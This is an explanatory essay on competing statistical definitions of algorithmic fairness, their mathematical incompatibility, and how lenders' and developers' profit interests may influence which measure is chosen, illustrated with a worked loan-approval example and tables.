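# Conflicting definitions of algorithmic fairness and the interests behind the choice of measure

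## What the competing definitions of fairness measure

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decision systems treat people and groups justly, and of how to tell. Such a system estimates, for instance, how likely a person is to repay a loan or be arrested again, and a bank, court or employer acts on the estimate. The organisation that builds the system is its developer, the organisation that uses it is the deployer, and the people it assesses are its decision subjects. Attempts to define fairness in computable terms predate current systems. Researchers in educational testing were proposing formal criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. There are now dozens of definitions, and a system can meet some and fail others on the same data.

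Someone has to choose among the competing definitions of fairness, and the choice affects who bears the system's mistakes. One view, called the interest argument, is that developers tend to prefer measures that suit themselves and the parties they answer to. Judging that claim requires knowing what each measure counts.

### Scores, thresholds and four kinds of result

Most decision systems work in two steps. A model turns the data on a person (income, credit history, past arrests) into a risk score, an estimate of how likely some outcome is. The deployer then sets a threshold, and people above it get a different decision from people below it. A positive prediction is a prediction that the outcome will occur. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If wrong positive and wrong negative predictions are equally harmful, the best threshold is the most accurate one, a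 probability of one half. The threshold should rise as wrong positive predictions become more harmful than wrong negative ones.

Suppose a lender scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. The outcome being predicted is repayment, and applicants with a positive prediction get a loan. In group A 60 people would repay, and in group B 30 would, so the groups' base rates (the shares who would repay) are 60 and 30 per cent. Suppose also, unrealistically, that we know whether every applicant would repay, including those who got no loan.

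| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays (true positive) | 48 | 24 |
| Approved, defaults (false positive) | 8 | 14 |
| Refused, would have repaid (false negative) | 12 | 6 |
| Refused, would have defaulted (true negative) | 32 | 56 |
| All approvals | 56 | 38 |

In lending, a false positive is a person who gets a loan and defaults. The lender loses money, and Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that the borrower may lose too, since a default can damage her credit score. A false negative is a person who was denied a loan but would have repaid it. In criminal justice, the positive prediction is the unfavorable one, rearrest, so a false positive is a person whom a court treats as dangerous but who would not have been rearrested.

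Hiding group membership from a system does little to prevent discrimination, because other features reveal it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it for that reason. Barocas and colleagues use the example of visits to Pinterest, which correlate only slightly with being female. One such feature is useless for identifying gender, but a browsing history contains many, and together they identify it quite well. The main definitions of fairness are therefore based on what a system does to each group, whatever data it used.

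### Measures that compare groups

*Demographic parity* requires that the groups receive the favourable decision equally often. If Ŷ = 1 means approval, the probability P(Ŷ = 1) must be the same in both groups. The lender approves 56 per cent of group A and 38 per cent of group B, so its decisions do not meet this requirement. Americans often express the gap as an impact ratio, the lower selection rate divided by the higher, which here is 38/56, or 0.68. Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for employment, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. Lenders compute the same figure and call it the "adverse impact ratio".

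A refused applicant from group B, a civil rights organisation or a regulator would ask for this number. They can also get it more easily than the other numbers, because they only need to count decisions and don't need to know who repaid.

Hardt and his co-authors think demographic parity is seriously flawed. A lender could pick borrowers carefully in group A and carelessly in group B and still pass, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. A lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would fail, because it would approve 60 in group A and 30 in group B. Its impact ratio would be 0.5, worse than the fallible lender's 0.68. To reach parity, the fallible lender could raise group B to 56 approvals, but at least 26 of those borrowers would default, since only 30 people in the group would repay. Or it could cut group A to 38 approvals, which would mean refusing at least 22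 people who would have repaid.

The defence of equal approval rates is that the base rates used in all of this arithmetic may not be a sound guide. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the outcome data may be wrong, wrong by different amounts for different groups, or accurate about a difference caused by injustice. Somebody who believes any of these has a reason to want equal approval rates regardless of the repayment figures.

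*Equalized odds*, which Hardt and his co-authors proposed as the alternative, requires that people with the same eventual outcome have the same chance of getting a loan, whichever group they belong to. The true positive rate, the share of eventual repayers who get a loan, must match across groups, and so must the false positive rate, the share of eventual defaulters who get one. Formally, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y) must be equal in both groups for y = 1 (repays) and for y = 0 (defaults). The lender meets both conditions. It approves 48 of 60 repayers in one group and 24 of 30 in the other, both 80 per cent, and 8 of 40 defaulters in one group and 14 of 70 in the other, both 20 per cent. A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, requires only equal true positive rates.

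This measure reflects the concerns of the person subject to the decision. A woman who would repay a loan wants to know her chance of getting it, and whether that chance would be better if she belonged to the other group. A perfect predictor always satisfies the measure. Hardt and colleagues also argue that it shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, which gives the decision-maker an incentive to collect better data.

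There are two standing objections to equalizing error rates across groups. First, when base rates differ, the most accurate predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so equalizing them means predicting less accurately than possible for at least one group. Second, a lender usually needs a separate threshold for each group to equalize the rates, and critics dislike this because it openly uses group membership.

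*Predictive parity* reverses the condition and requires a positive prediction to be right equally often in every group, so P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1) must match. The lender fails this test by a wide margin. In group A, 48 of its 56 approved borrowers repay, or 86 per cent, compared with 24 of 38 in group B, or 63 per cent. This measure matters to the lender itself, or to an investor who buys the loans. Mitchell and her co-authors make the same division. Error rates group people by their actual outcomes, which is closer to the viewpoint of the people judged, while predictive parity groups them by the decision they received, which is the decision-maker's viewpoint. The practical argument for the decision-maker's viewpoint is that on the day of the decision nobody knows who will repay, and only the prediction is available.

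The three measures differ on which group, if either, the lender treats unfairly. By demographic parity, it disadvantages group B. By predictive parity, it looks, if anything, lenient towards group B, since more than a third of the borrowers it approves there default. By equalized odds, it treats the two groups alike (its overall accuracy is also the same, at 80 per cent). Better engineering would not reconcile all three measures, because when base rates differ, even a perfect predictor fails demographic parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that when base rates differ, a predictor that makes both false positive and false negative errors cannot have predictive parity and also satisfy equalized odds, which requires both error rates to be equal across groups.

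Predictive parity applies to yes-or-no decisions. Its counterpart for scores is *calibration within groups*, which requires that 70 in 100 people with a score of 70 per cent repay, in both group A and group B. A loan officer who reads scores as probabilities depends on calibration, because without it she would have to know an applicant's group to interpret a score of 70 per cent.

Calibration and predictive parity are easy to confuse, but Chouldechova warns that a well-calibrated score can fail predictive parity once someone applies a threshold. Suppose a lender approves 50 people in each group, all with accurate repayment scores of either 90 or 60 per cent. If group A has 40 people at 90 and 10 at 60, and group B has the reverse, then 42 of group A's borrowers repay (84 per cent), compared with 33 of group B's (66 per cent).

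Models often end up calibrated without any effort to make them so. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model, with no fairness adjustment, to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes, and the researchers conclude that requiring calibration "may not be much of an intervention". Calibration without adjustment does depend on the model being able to detect group membership, directly or through other features. A developer that advertises calibration may therefore be advertising what ordinary training produced. This makes calibration a convenient measure to choose, but a developer with no strategy would also be likely to satisfy it, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two cases apart.

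### Measures that compare individuals

Group measures constrain averages, and an average can look fine while particular people get absurd treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed *individual fairness* instead: the system should treat similar people similarly. They made this exact by letting the system assign each person a probability of each decision, and by assuming a distance d(x, y) that records how different two people are for the task at hand. The rule is then

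D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where M(x) is the set of probabilities for person x and D measures how far apart two such sets are. If two loan applicants are at distance 0.1, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points.

This definition depends on d, the metric for how similar two people are. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives roughly this example of the difficulty: whether a job applicant with a bachelor's degree and a year's experience is closer to one with a master's degree and the same experience or to some third candidate, and by how much. No formula gives the answer. Dwork and her co-authors called the metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They did not trust the company doing the classifying to supply it. They expected that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that it would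 be public and open to revision.

The people questioned for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) still overwhelmingly described fairness in this way, usually in terms of qualifications, which leaves open who decides what counts as a qualification. Recent work tries to derive the metric from people's judgments. In *Elicited Adaptation* (2026), ten annotators judge 500 pairs of criminal defendants for each of two populations, Black and white, and say whether the two people in each pair are "similarly situated". The cards show age, sex, charge and criminal history but leave out race, and a tied vote counts as "not similar". These decisions are sensible, but they are still choices, as is the selection of the annotators.

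A decision meets the standard of *counterfactual fairness* for a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different demographic group and had everything that group membership causes changed too. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car insurer that cannot observe aggressive driving and so charges more for red cars, which aggressive drivers like. Members of a certain race also tend to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. The insurer therefore overcharges them, even though it does not use race to set prices. Its pricing fails the counterfactual test because changing a driver's race changes the likely colour of her car and hence her premium.

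Testing for counterfactual fairness requires a causal model, which states what causes what. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tax authority that scores people for fraud, and a local man, Bob, whose income is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model holds that being local adds 0.2 to income, Bob would earn 0.7 as an immigrant, and the authority must give both incomes the same fraud score to be fair to him. If the model has no link between nationality and income, Bob would still earn 0.9 as an immigrant, so any system that looks only at income passes automatically.

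Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different causal graphs. Valério and colleagues found that, on artificial data, different background assumptions could support or refute an audit's verdict. On two real datasets, however, the method detected well-known biases with high confidence even when they assumed very little. More data will not fully settle which graph is right because, as Kusner and colleagues acknowledge, infinitely many sets of causal equations fit the same observations, and causal assumptions are generally unfalsifiable. Whoever draws the graph therefore has some control over the audit's result.

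### The recorded outcome

Equalized odds, equal opportunity, predictive parity and calibration all compare predictions with recorded outcomes, and someone has to define what counts as each outcome. In the Federal Reserve credit data that Barocas and his co-authors analyse, a person counts as a bad risk if she was 90 days late on one or more accounts, or acquired a public record item or a new collection agency account, even if she repaid the loan in question in full. In criminal justice the usual record is rearrest, which depends on where the police patrol as well as on what people do. If officers arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group will have a higher base rate in the data. A system that reproduces this difference can look well calibrated, because the audit checks its scores against the same records.

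Errors in recorded outcomes can let a lender pass a fairness audit it should fail. Suppose the lender judged its refused applicants by their history with other banks, and that ten of the 56 people in group B whom it recorded as would-be defaulters would have repaid. Mitchell and her co-authors say this could happen because immigrant communities have historically relied more on informal lending, which formal credit records miss. Group B then contains 40 people who would repay, not 30. The lender approved 24 of them, so the true positive rate is 60 per cent, against 80 in group A, but the audit would still report equalized odds.

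Demographic parity avoids this trouble because it ignores outcomes altogether, and Mitchell and her co-authors count that among the reasons to use it.

Often the outcome is never recorded. A bank doesn't learn whether the people it turned away would have repaid, and a court cannot observe whether a defendant it detained would have reoffended if released. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. A lender can still check demographic parity and predictive parity from its own books, because they require only the selection rate in each group and the share of approved borrowers who repay. To calculate the true positive rate, it also needs to know how many rejected applicants would have repaid (the 12 and the 6 in the bottom half of the table), which it can only estimate. A lender that publishes its predictive values but not its error rates may be protecting itself, or it may not have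 the data to calculate them.

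## Why the definitions cannot all hold at once

The lender in the worked example satisfies equalized odds but fails predictive parity. It cannot pass both tests if it approves any defaulters. The reason takes a few lines of algebra, which Chouldechova set out during a dispute over COMPAS, a criminal risk score that its maker judged fair and reporters judged biased. Matsui Smola and Smola recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) that, before COMPAS, early researchers on fairness in testing had already shown that their own criteria could not all hold together.

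### An identity from four counts

Four counts describe a lender's decisions on a group: approved repayers (TP), approved defaulters (FP), refused repayers (FN) and refused defaulters (TN). If the group has N members and a share p of them would repay, then TP + FN = pN and FP + TN = (1 − p)N. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of repayers who get a loan, so TP = TPR × pN. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of approved borrowers who repay, so FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing FP by the number of defaulters, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

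FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A the three factors are 60/40, 8/48 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.2. For group B they are 30/70, 14/24 and 0.8, which also multiply to 0.2.

Now suppose an investor wants approvals in group B to be as reliable as those in group A, where 6 in 7 approved borrowers repay, and the lender still wants to approve 80 per cent of B's repayers. The lender can then approve 24 repayers and only 4 defaulters from B. B's false positive rate falls to 4 in 70, or 5.7 per cent, while A's stays at 20 per cent. A defaulter from group A is now 3.5 times as likely to get a loan as one from group B. This factor equals the ratio between the two groups' odds of repayment (60 to 40 and 30 to 70), so changing the model won't remove it. Lowering the reliability of A's approvals to B's original level doesn't help either, because the lender would have to approve 28 of A's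 40 defaulters, which would make A's false positive rate 70 per cent against B's 20.

The identity allows one exception. If PPV is 1, the right-hand side is zero whatever the base rate, so a lender that approved no defaulters and half the repayers in each group would pass both tests. The share of refused applicants who would have repaid would still differ, at 43 per cent in group A and 18 per cent in group B.

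Adding demographic parity makes the conflict worse. If the lender raises group B's approvals to 56 to match group A, group B's PPV is at most 54 per cent (30 of 56), compared with 86 per cent in group A, and at least 37 per cent of group B's defaulters get a loan.

### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a counterpart for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

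- calibration within groups;
- balance for the positive class, meaning that the people for whom the outcome occurs have the same average score in both groups;
- balance for the negative class, meaning the same for the people for whom it does not occur.

The two balance conditions apply the idea of equalized odds to scores. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

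The proof is short. If 100 people in one group have a calibrated score of 0.7, then 70 of them repay, and their scores also add up to 70. The same holds at every other score, so the total of all scores in a group equals its number of repayers, pN. Let y be the average score of repayers and x the average score of defaulters. Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups. Writing the total score in terms of these averages and dividing by N gives

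(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

For each group, x and y must therefore lie on a straight line, and groups with different base rates have different lines. If repayers average 0.80, then defaulters must average 0.30 in group A but about 0.09 in group B. The two lines meet only where y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the groups share a line, and any point on it works for both.

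Neither exception helps much. When base rates are equal, at least one score meets all three conditions, but it may be the useless one that gives everybody the base rate. Perfect prediction is impossible when people with identical records go on to behave differently. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only in a situation close to one of the two exceptions. The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced. Raghavan later stressed, in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, that the theorem therefore applies to human judges as much as to software, so abolishing the algorithm would not remove the conflict.

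### Which pairs can coexist

Building on earlier work by Barocas and colleagues, Matsui Smola and Smola examine whether a score can satisfy any two of three definitions of fairness: the score has the same distribution in both groups; it has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome; and any given score means the same thing in both groups. When base rates differ, the first and third cannot both hold, and the other pairs can hold only if the score is worthless or perfect. If the base rates are 0.6 in group A and 0.3 in group B, a calibrated score must have those averages, so its distribution can't be the same in both.

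Two definitions are easier to satisfy together when decisions are yes-or-no, because predictive parity concerns only approvals and equal opportunity concerns only repayers. For each pair of definitions, the table shows a set of decisions for the lender's two groups, with base rates of 60 and 30 per cent, that satisfies both.

| Pair of definitions | Can both hold? | Decisions that satisfy both |
|---|---|---|
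| Equalized odds and demographic parity | Only if repayers and defaulters have the same chance of a loan | A lottery that approves 56 per cent of everyone |
| Equalized odds and predictive parity | Only if the lender approves no defaulters | 30 repayers from A, 15 from B |
| Equal opportunity and predictive parity | Yes | 48 repayers and 8 defaulters from A; 24 and 4 from B |
| Equal opportunity and demographic parity | Yes | 48 repayers and 8 defaulters from A; 24 and 32 from B |
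| Demographic parity and predictive parity | Yes | 24 repayers and 4 defaulters from each group |

Each "yes" in the table leaves the groups unequal on some other measure. In the last row, the lender approves 80 per cent of the repayers in group B but only 40 per cent of those in group A. In the row above it, 43 per cent of B's borrowers repay, against 86 per cent of A's. The table also leaves out whether any real model could make these decisions. To get from its present decisions to the third row, the lender would have to identify and refuse ten more of B's defaulters without refusing any more repayers. Raising B's threshold would exclude some repayers too, so the decisions would no longer satisfy equal opportunity.

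The first row follows from a formula worth having. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both error rates match across groups, the approval rates differ by

(gap in base rates) × (TPR − FPR),

which for the lender is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. That is exactly the difference between its 56 and 38 per cent. The gap closes only if TPR equals FPR, in which case the lender might as well draw lots. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, recommends for this reason that auditors compare base rates before they enforce or rely on demographic parity.

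Matsui Smola and Smola's main theorem is that whenever the data of two groups differ in any way, a system can pass every test on a finite list and still fail some other test, even if the base rates are equal. A "test" here can be almost any statistical comparison of the two groups' features, and failing many of these would concern nobody. In the COMPAS data, the difference left over after the two most informative tests was already too small to measure. Still, a developer that reports passing five fairness metrics has not shown that its system would pass others.

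### Giving up half a condition

One response is to keep calibration and require only one kind of error to match across groups. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that this is sometimes possible but can require making predictions worse for one group. Suppose a calibrated score gives repayers an average of 0.80 in group A and 0.65 in group B, and the lender cannot predict better for group B. To equalize the averages, it must make its predictions for group A worse. The paper's method replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of group A with the group's base rate, 0.6. Doing this to three quarters of the group lowers its repayers' average to 0.65 and keeps the scores calibrated.

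This harms randomly chosen creditworthy people in group A without helping anyone in group B. It also worsens the other error, raising the average for A's defaulters from 0.30 to 0.53 while the average for B's stays at 0.15. The method would have failed if B's repayers had averaged less than 0.6, because even giving everyone in group A the base rate would have left A's repayers with a higher average.

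Pleiss and colleagues proved that no calibrated alternative makes fewer errors, given the best scores available for each group. They then tested the method on three datasets. On census income data, it equalized false negatives between women and men but widened the gap in false positives. On heart disease data, the change did little harm, mainly because the two age groups were already nearly equal on the chosen mixture of errors. On COMPAS scores, there was no solution. They advised choosing either calibration or equal error rates, but thought better data on the badly predicted group would help more than either.

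Other proposals apply the conditions at different stages. Raghavan's survey describes work by Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), who showed that a score can be calibrated while the decisions a person makes by applying a threshold to it have equal error rates. The example lender may be such a case, but its approvals still fail predictive parity, so an investor who buys the loans would have the same complaint as before. A model can also refer some cases to a human. If the remaining cases have equal base rates across groups, the model can meet all three of Kleinberg's conditions on those. The referred cases still need a decision, however, and the theorem applies to the whole process, including the human's decisions.

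### Allowing a margin

Practitioners rarely demand exact equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that allowing small differences between groups removes much of the conflict. Part of its analysis looks at false positives, false negatives and overall accuracy, but those three measures do not strictly conflict. The example lender matches all three exactly across groups, at 20, 20 and 80 per cent.

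The harder combination replaces accuracy with predictive value. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that satisfy the arithmetic for both groups, over all pairs of base rates. With no tolerance they found 3,640, all for groups with equal base rates. With a tolerance of ten points they found 199,314. With a tolerance of five points, there were many solutions as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points, and more when the base rates were near 50 per cent.

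A tolerance can help even the example lender, whose groups are 30 points apart, but only if the lender predicts repayment much better. If it approved 48 repayers and 3 defaulters in group A, and 25 repayers and 3 defaulters in group B, all its rates would match to within five points. That would mean approving 6 defaulters in total, down from 22 at present.

Bell and his co-authors also searched real data: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese pupils' results, Taiwanese loan customers, Bangladeshi diabetes patients and US census surveys. They paired outcomes with sensitive attributes such as sex, race or rural residence, making 32 combinations. For each, they looked for a list of people to select that kept the ratios between the groups' false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values between 0.8 and 1.2, with no loss of precision. In 29 of the 32, they found such a list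 for at least one list length. The three exceptions were Ukrainian language results by sex, German results by rural or urban home, and Taiwanese defaults by education. In each, the highest group base rate was more than twice the lowest.

This is encouraging, but 29 out of 32 overstates how encouraging it is. The search used the true outcomes to pick people, so it showed only that a fair list exists. A model that sees only the available features may be unable to find that list, a question Bell and colleagues leave open. The ratio test is also lenient for short lists. In the diabetes data, 90 per cent of the women and 45 per cent of the men had the condition, and suitable lists existed only when they covered 5 to 10 per cent of patients. Lists that short miss nearly everyone who is ill. If one caught 3 per cent of the ill women and 17 per cent of the ill men, the false negative rates would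 be 97 and 83 per cent. Their ratio of 0.86 would pass that part of the test, even though an ill man would be more than five times as likely as an ill woman to get help.

### Using causes to choose

Another approach accepts that the measures conflict and looks for a reason to prefer one. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, start from counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. They show that, depending on how the data became biased, this standard is equivalent to a different group measure:

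- If the recorded outcome is wrong in a way that depends on group, it is equivalent to demographic parity. Their example is police bias that affects whose crimes lead to prosecution, while actual offending does not depend on race.
- If the outcome and group membership both affect who enters the data, it is equivalent to equalized odds. This could happen with lab results, if sick people and wealthier people are both more likely to get tested.
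- If people's features and group membership affect who enters the data, it is equivalent to calibration. A bank may have records only for the kinds of people who chose to deal with it.

This would be a principled way to settle the matter, and an auditor could check counterfactual fairness with an ordinary group statistic. But it depends on the strong assumption that group membership has no real effect on the outcome and that the link between them in the data is an artefact, which Anthis and Veitch call "purely spurious" association. If discrimination in the job market lowers a group's wages, and lower wages cause defaults, the assumption is false and the equivalences no longer follow. Two people who disagree about why group B repays less often will still disagree about the measure, but evidence can inform their disagreement about the cause.

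### Changing the base rates

The remaining way to satisfy the definitions together is to make the base rates equal, but doing so only in the data is risky. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The groups then appeared equal on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10 per cent.

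The theorems treat base rates as fixed, but *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops that assumption. If people change their behavior in response to how a system treats them, the groups' base rates can change, and predictive parity and equal error rates can become compatible. A lender might hope for this over several years, but it has to decide on current applicants under current base rates.

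### How large the conflict is

How much has to give depends on the gap in base rates and on how well the system predicts. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, made this exact for scores that are calibrated over the population as a whole. They add up three kinds of unfairness, each with its own weight: miscalibration within groups, imbalance among people for whom the outcome occurs, and imbalance among the rest. The sum always equals

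(mean squared error of the score) × (group A's share of the positives − its share of the negatives).

The paper calls this the total unfairness budget. In the lending example, the squared error is 0.159 when approvals and refusals are treated as a two-valued score. Group A supplies 67 per cent of the repayers and 36 per cent of the defaulters, a difference of 0.303 before rounding. Multiplying the two figures gives a budget of 0.048. Because the lender's error rates are the same for both groups, the whole budget takes the form of differences between the groups in how reliable its approvals and refusals are.

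A fairness adjustment that doesn't change accuracy can only move unfairness from one measure to another, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total. When Elzayn and Goldin tried standard fairness methods on COMPAS data, most reduced accuracy and increased total unfairness. The total is a limited guide to harm because unfairness in opposite directions cancels out and the weights come from the mathematics, not from a judgment about which errors are worse. The result also weakens when the outcome can take many values. Elzayn and Goldin construct an imperfect predictor of such an outcome that is calibrated and balanced for two groups with different averages. Their example requires a rather special pattern in the data, and the original theorem would still apply to a lender that recorded only "repaid" or "defaulted".

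They conclude that accuracy and fairness go together, which is true of the measures they include. They leave out demographic parity, for which greater accuracy goes with less fairness. In the next table, equalized odds holds and group A's base rate stays at 60 per cent, while group B's base rate and the quality of prediction vary.

| Base rate in B | TPR and FPR in both groups | Gap in predictive value | Gap in approval rates |
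|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% and 20% | 6 points | 6 points |
| 50% | 95% and 5% | 2 points | 9 points |
| 30% | 80% and 20% | 23 points | 18 points |
| 30% | 95% and 5% | 8 points | 27 points |
| 10% | 95% and 5% | 29 points | 45 points |

Better prediction narrows the gap in predictive value but widens the gap in approvals, which equals the gap in base rates when prediction is perfect. Better data can therefore ease the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity, but not the conflict between equal error rates and demographic parity. By Matsui Smola and Smola's bound, if the lender kept its error rates equal and allowed its approval rates to differ by only five points, TPR could exceed FPR by at most 17 points. To approve 80 per cent of repayers, it would have to approve at least 63 per cent of defaulters.

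When base rates differ by ten percentage points and the model is good, a developer may be able to come within a few points of meeting most critics' demands at once. When they differ by 30 points, the developer has to disappoint some critics. The mathematics doesn't determine which ones, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly declined to recommend a measure. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that a court might put equal error rates first and an employer equal selection rates, but they leave the decision to the system's designer.

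## The argument that interests shape the choice of measure

If the mathematics leaves the choice of measure to a system's designer, it matters what the designer stands to gain or lose from that choice. The starting point for this concern was a conference tutorial, *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics*, in which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2018) described the definitions as "laden with values and politics". He thought the search for one true definition was unfruitful because technical considerations cannot settle a moral dispute.

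One of his slides, which Stoyanovich (2020) adapted for a university course in *Algorithmic Fairness (continued)*, lists three questions beside a single table of results from a criminal risk score. The decision-maker wants to know how many of the people labelled high-risk will reoffend. The defendant wants to know how likely he is to be mislabelled high-risk. Society's question is whether the selected group is demographically balanced.

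These questions correspond roughly to predictive parity, equalized odds and demographic parity, which led to three different conclusions about the example lender. But members of society want different things. In *Value Cards* (2020), a classroom toolkit about criminal risk scores, students who play community members may want fewer false negatives because they worry about safety, while those who play fairness advocates may want a smaller gap between African American and white defendants.

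Matching measures to parties accuses nobody by itself, but the interest argument adds two premises, that the developer or deployer usually chooses the measure and that organisations tend to avoid rules that cost them money. If both are true, the measures in use will tend to be those that address the decision-maker's question. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A team may propose several measures in good faith, and its managers may drop the ones that reduce revenue. A few years later, the people who work with the remaining measure will see it as a matter of principle.

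### What each rule would earn the lender

Suppose the lender gains 1 on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default. The gains from four repaid loans then offset the loss from one default, so the lender breaks even on a borrower with an 80 per cent chance of repaying. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the most profitable threshold. If the lender neither gains nor loses on refusals, the formula reduces to loss/(loss + gain), which is 4/5 in this example.

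| Rule | Approvals in A | Approvals in B | Profit on A | Profit on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds (present decisions) | 48 repay, 8 default | 24 repay, 14 default | +16 | −32 | −16 |
| Predictive parity | 48 repay, 8 default | 24 repay, 4 default | +16 | +8 | +24 |
| Equal approval rates, raising B to 56 | 48 repay, 8 default | 30 repay, 26 default | +16 | −74 | −58 |
| Equal approval rates, 28 in each group | 24 repay, 4 default | 24 repay, 4 default | +8 | +8 | +16 |
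| Impact ratio of 0.8 | 30 repay, 5 default | 24 repay, 4 default | +10 | +8 | +18 |

The lender would do better than it does now by refusing everybody in group B, which would leave it with +16. The −58 is its best possible result if it raises B's approvals to A's level, because that figure assumes the lender approves all 30 of B's repayers.

The table overstates the advantage of predictive parity, however, because the lender would need a better model to single out the ten extra defaulters in group B. If it instead raised B's threshold and approved 12 repayers and 2 defaulters, approvals would still be equally reliable in both groups, and the lender would earn +20. But much of the burden would fall on B's creditworthy applicants, because 18 of the 30 would go without a loan, up from 6 at present.

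Profit also depends on where the lender sets its thresholds, so no measure has a fixed effect on profit. If stricter thresholds approved 60 per cent of repayers and 10 per cent of defaulters in both groups, the lender would earn 10 in total under equalized odds, although it would still lose 10 on group B.

Some rules also cost a lender more than others on real credit data. Hardt and colleagues compared rules on US credit scores, using a break-even repayment rate of 82 per cent. They measured each rule against the profit of a lender free to set the most profitable threshold for each racial group. A single threshold for everybody kept 99.3 per cent of that profit, equal opportunity 92.8 per cent, equalized odds 80.2 per cent and demographic parity 69.8 per cent. A lender would therefore have a reason to prefer a single threshold, and to offer equal opportunity if its critics wanted something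 more.

The choice between theories of justice can also cost a lender money. On German credit data, Gupta and colleagues compared a Rawlsian standard, which judges a policy by how well the worst-off group does, with an egalitarian one, which penalises any inequality between groups. With separate thresholds for each group, the lender could keep about 98 per cent of its maximum profit under the Rawlsian standard. Removing all inequality left it with less than 75 per cent. Both standards have serious philosophical defenders, so a lender could justify choosing the more profitable one on philosophical grounds.

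A fairness constraint that costs a lender money does not necessarily help borrowers. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) examined 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and included a setting where a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned. The paper found that fairness constraints lowered the bank's expected profit from white borrowers and harmed Black borrowers. Borrowers suffer from defaults too, so a lender that resists approving more people may sometimes be protecting them, whatever its motive.

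### Why calibration is usually cheap

Strictly speaking, the lender needs calibration rather than predictive parity. It wants every borrower it approves to have at least an 80 per cent chance of repaying. If the score is calibrated, the lender can take it at face value in either group and apply one threshold to everybody. Predictive parity fails if most approved borrowers have a 95 per cent chance in group A and an 85 per cent chance in group B. But the lender still earns 0.25 on average from each borrower at 85 per cent (0.85 − 4 × 0.15), so it has no reason to turn them away.

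Calibration also tends to come without extra work. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved this for ordinary training, in which a developer looks for the score with the smallest average error and imposes no fairness condition. Their calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the actual rate of the outcome among members of her group with that score. When training minimises squared error, the bound is

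calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess error).

The excess error is the score's mean squared error minus that of the best possible score based on the same features plus group membership. A score that predicts nearly as well as possible therefore cannot be badly miscalibrated for either group.

The guarantee needs three things:

- The developer must train with squared error, logistic loss or another error measure that has similar mathematical properties. The first two are standard.
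- The data and the type of model must be good enough to get close to the best score.
- The features must either reveal group membership or make it irrelevant to the prediction.

The third condition can fail. Suppose the lender's data contain no information about individual applicants or their groups, so the lender gives everyone the average score of 45 per cent. Group A repays 60 per cent of the time and group B 30 per cent, so the score is off by 15 points for each group. The excess error of 0.0225 gives a bound of 60 points, which holds but is very loose.

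The bound is also weaker for small groups. With an excess error of 0.0001, the average gap can be at most 4 points over the whole population, but up to 20 points for a group making up 1 per cent of it. In experiments on census income data and on defendants from Broward County, Florida, Liu and colleagues found that scores were fairly close to calibrated for many groupings, even when the model did not use the group attribute.

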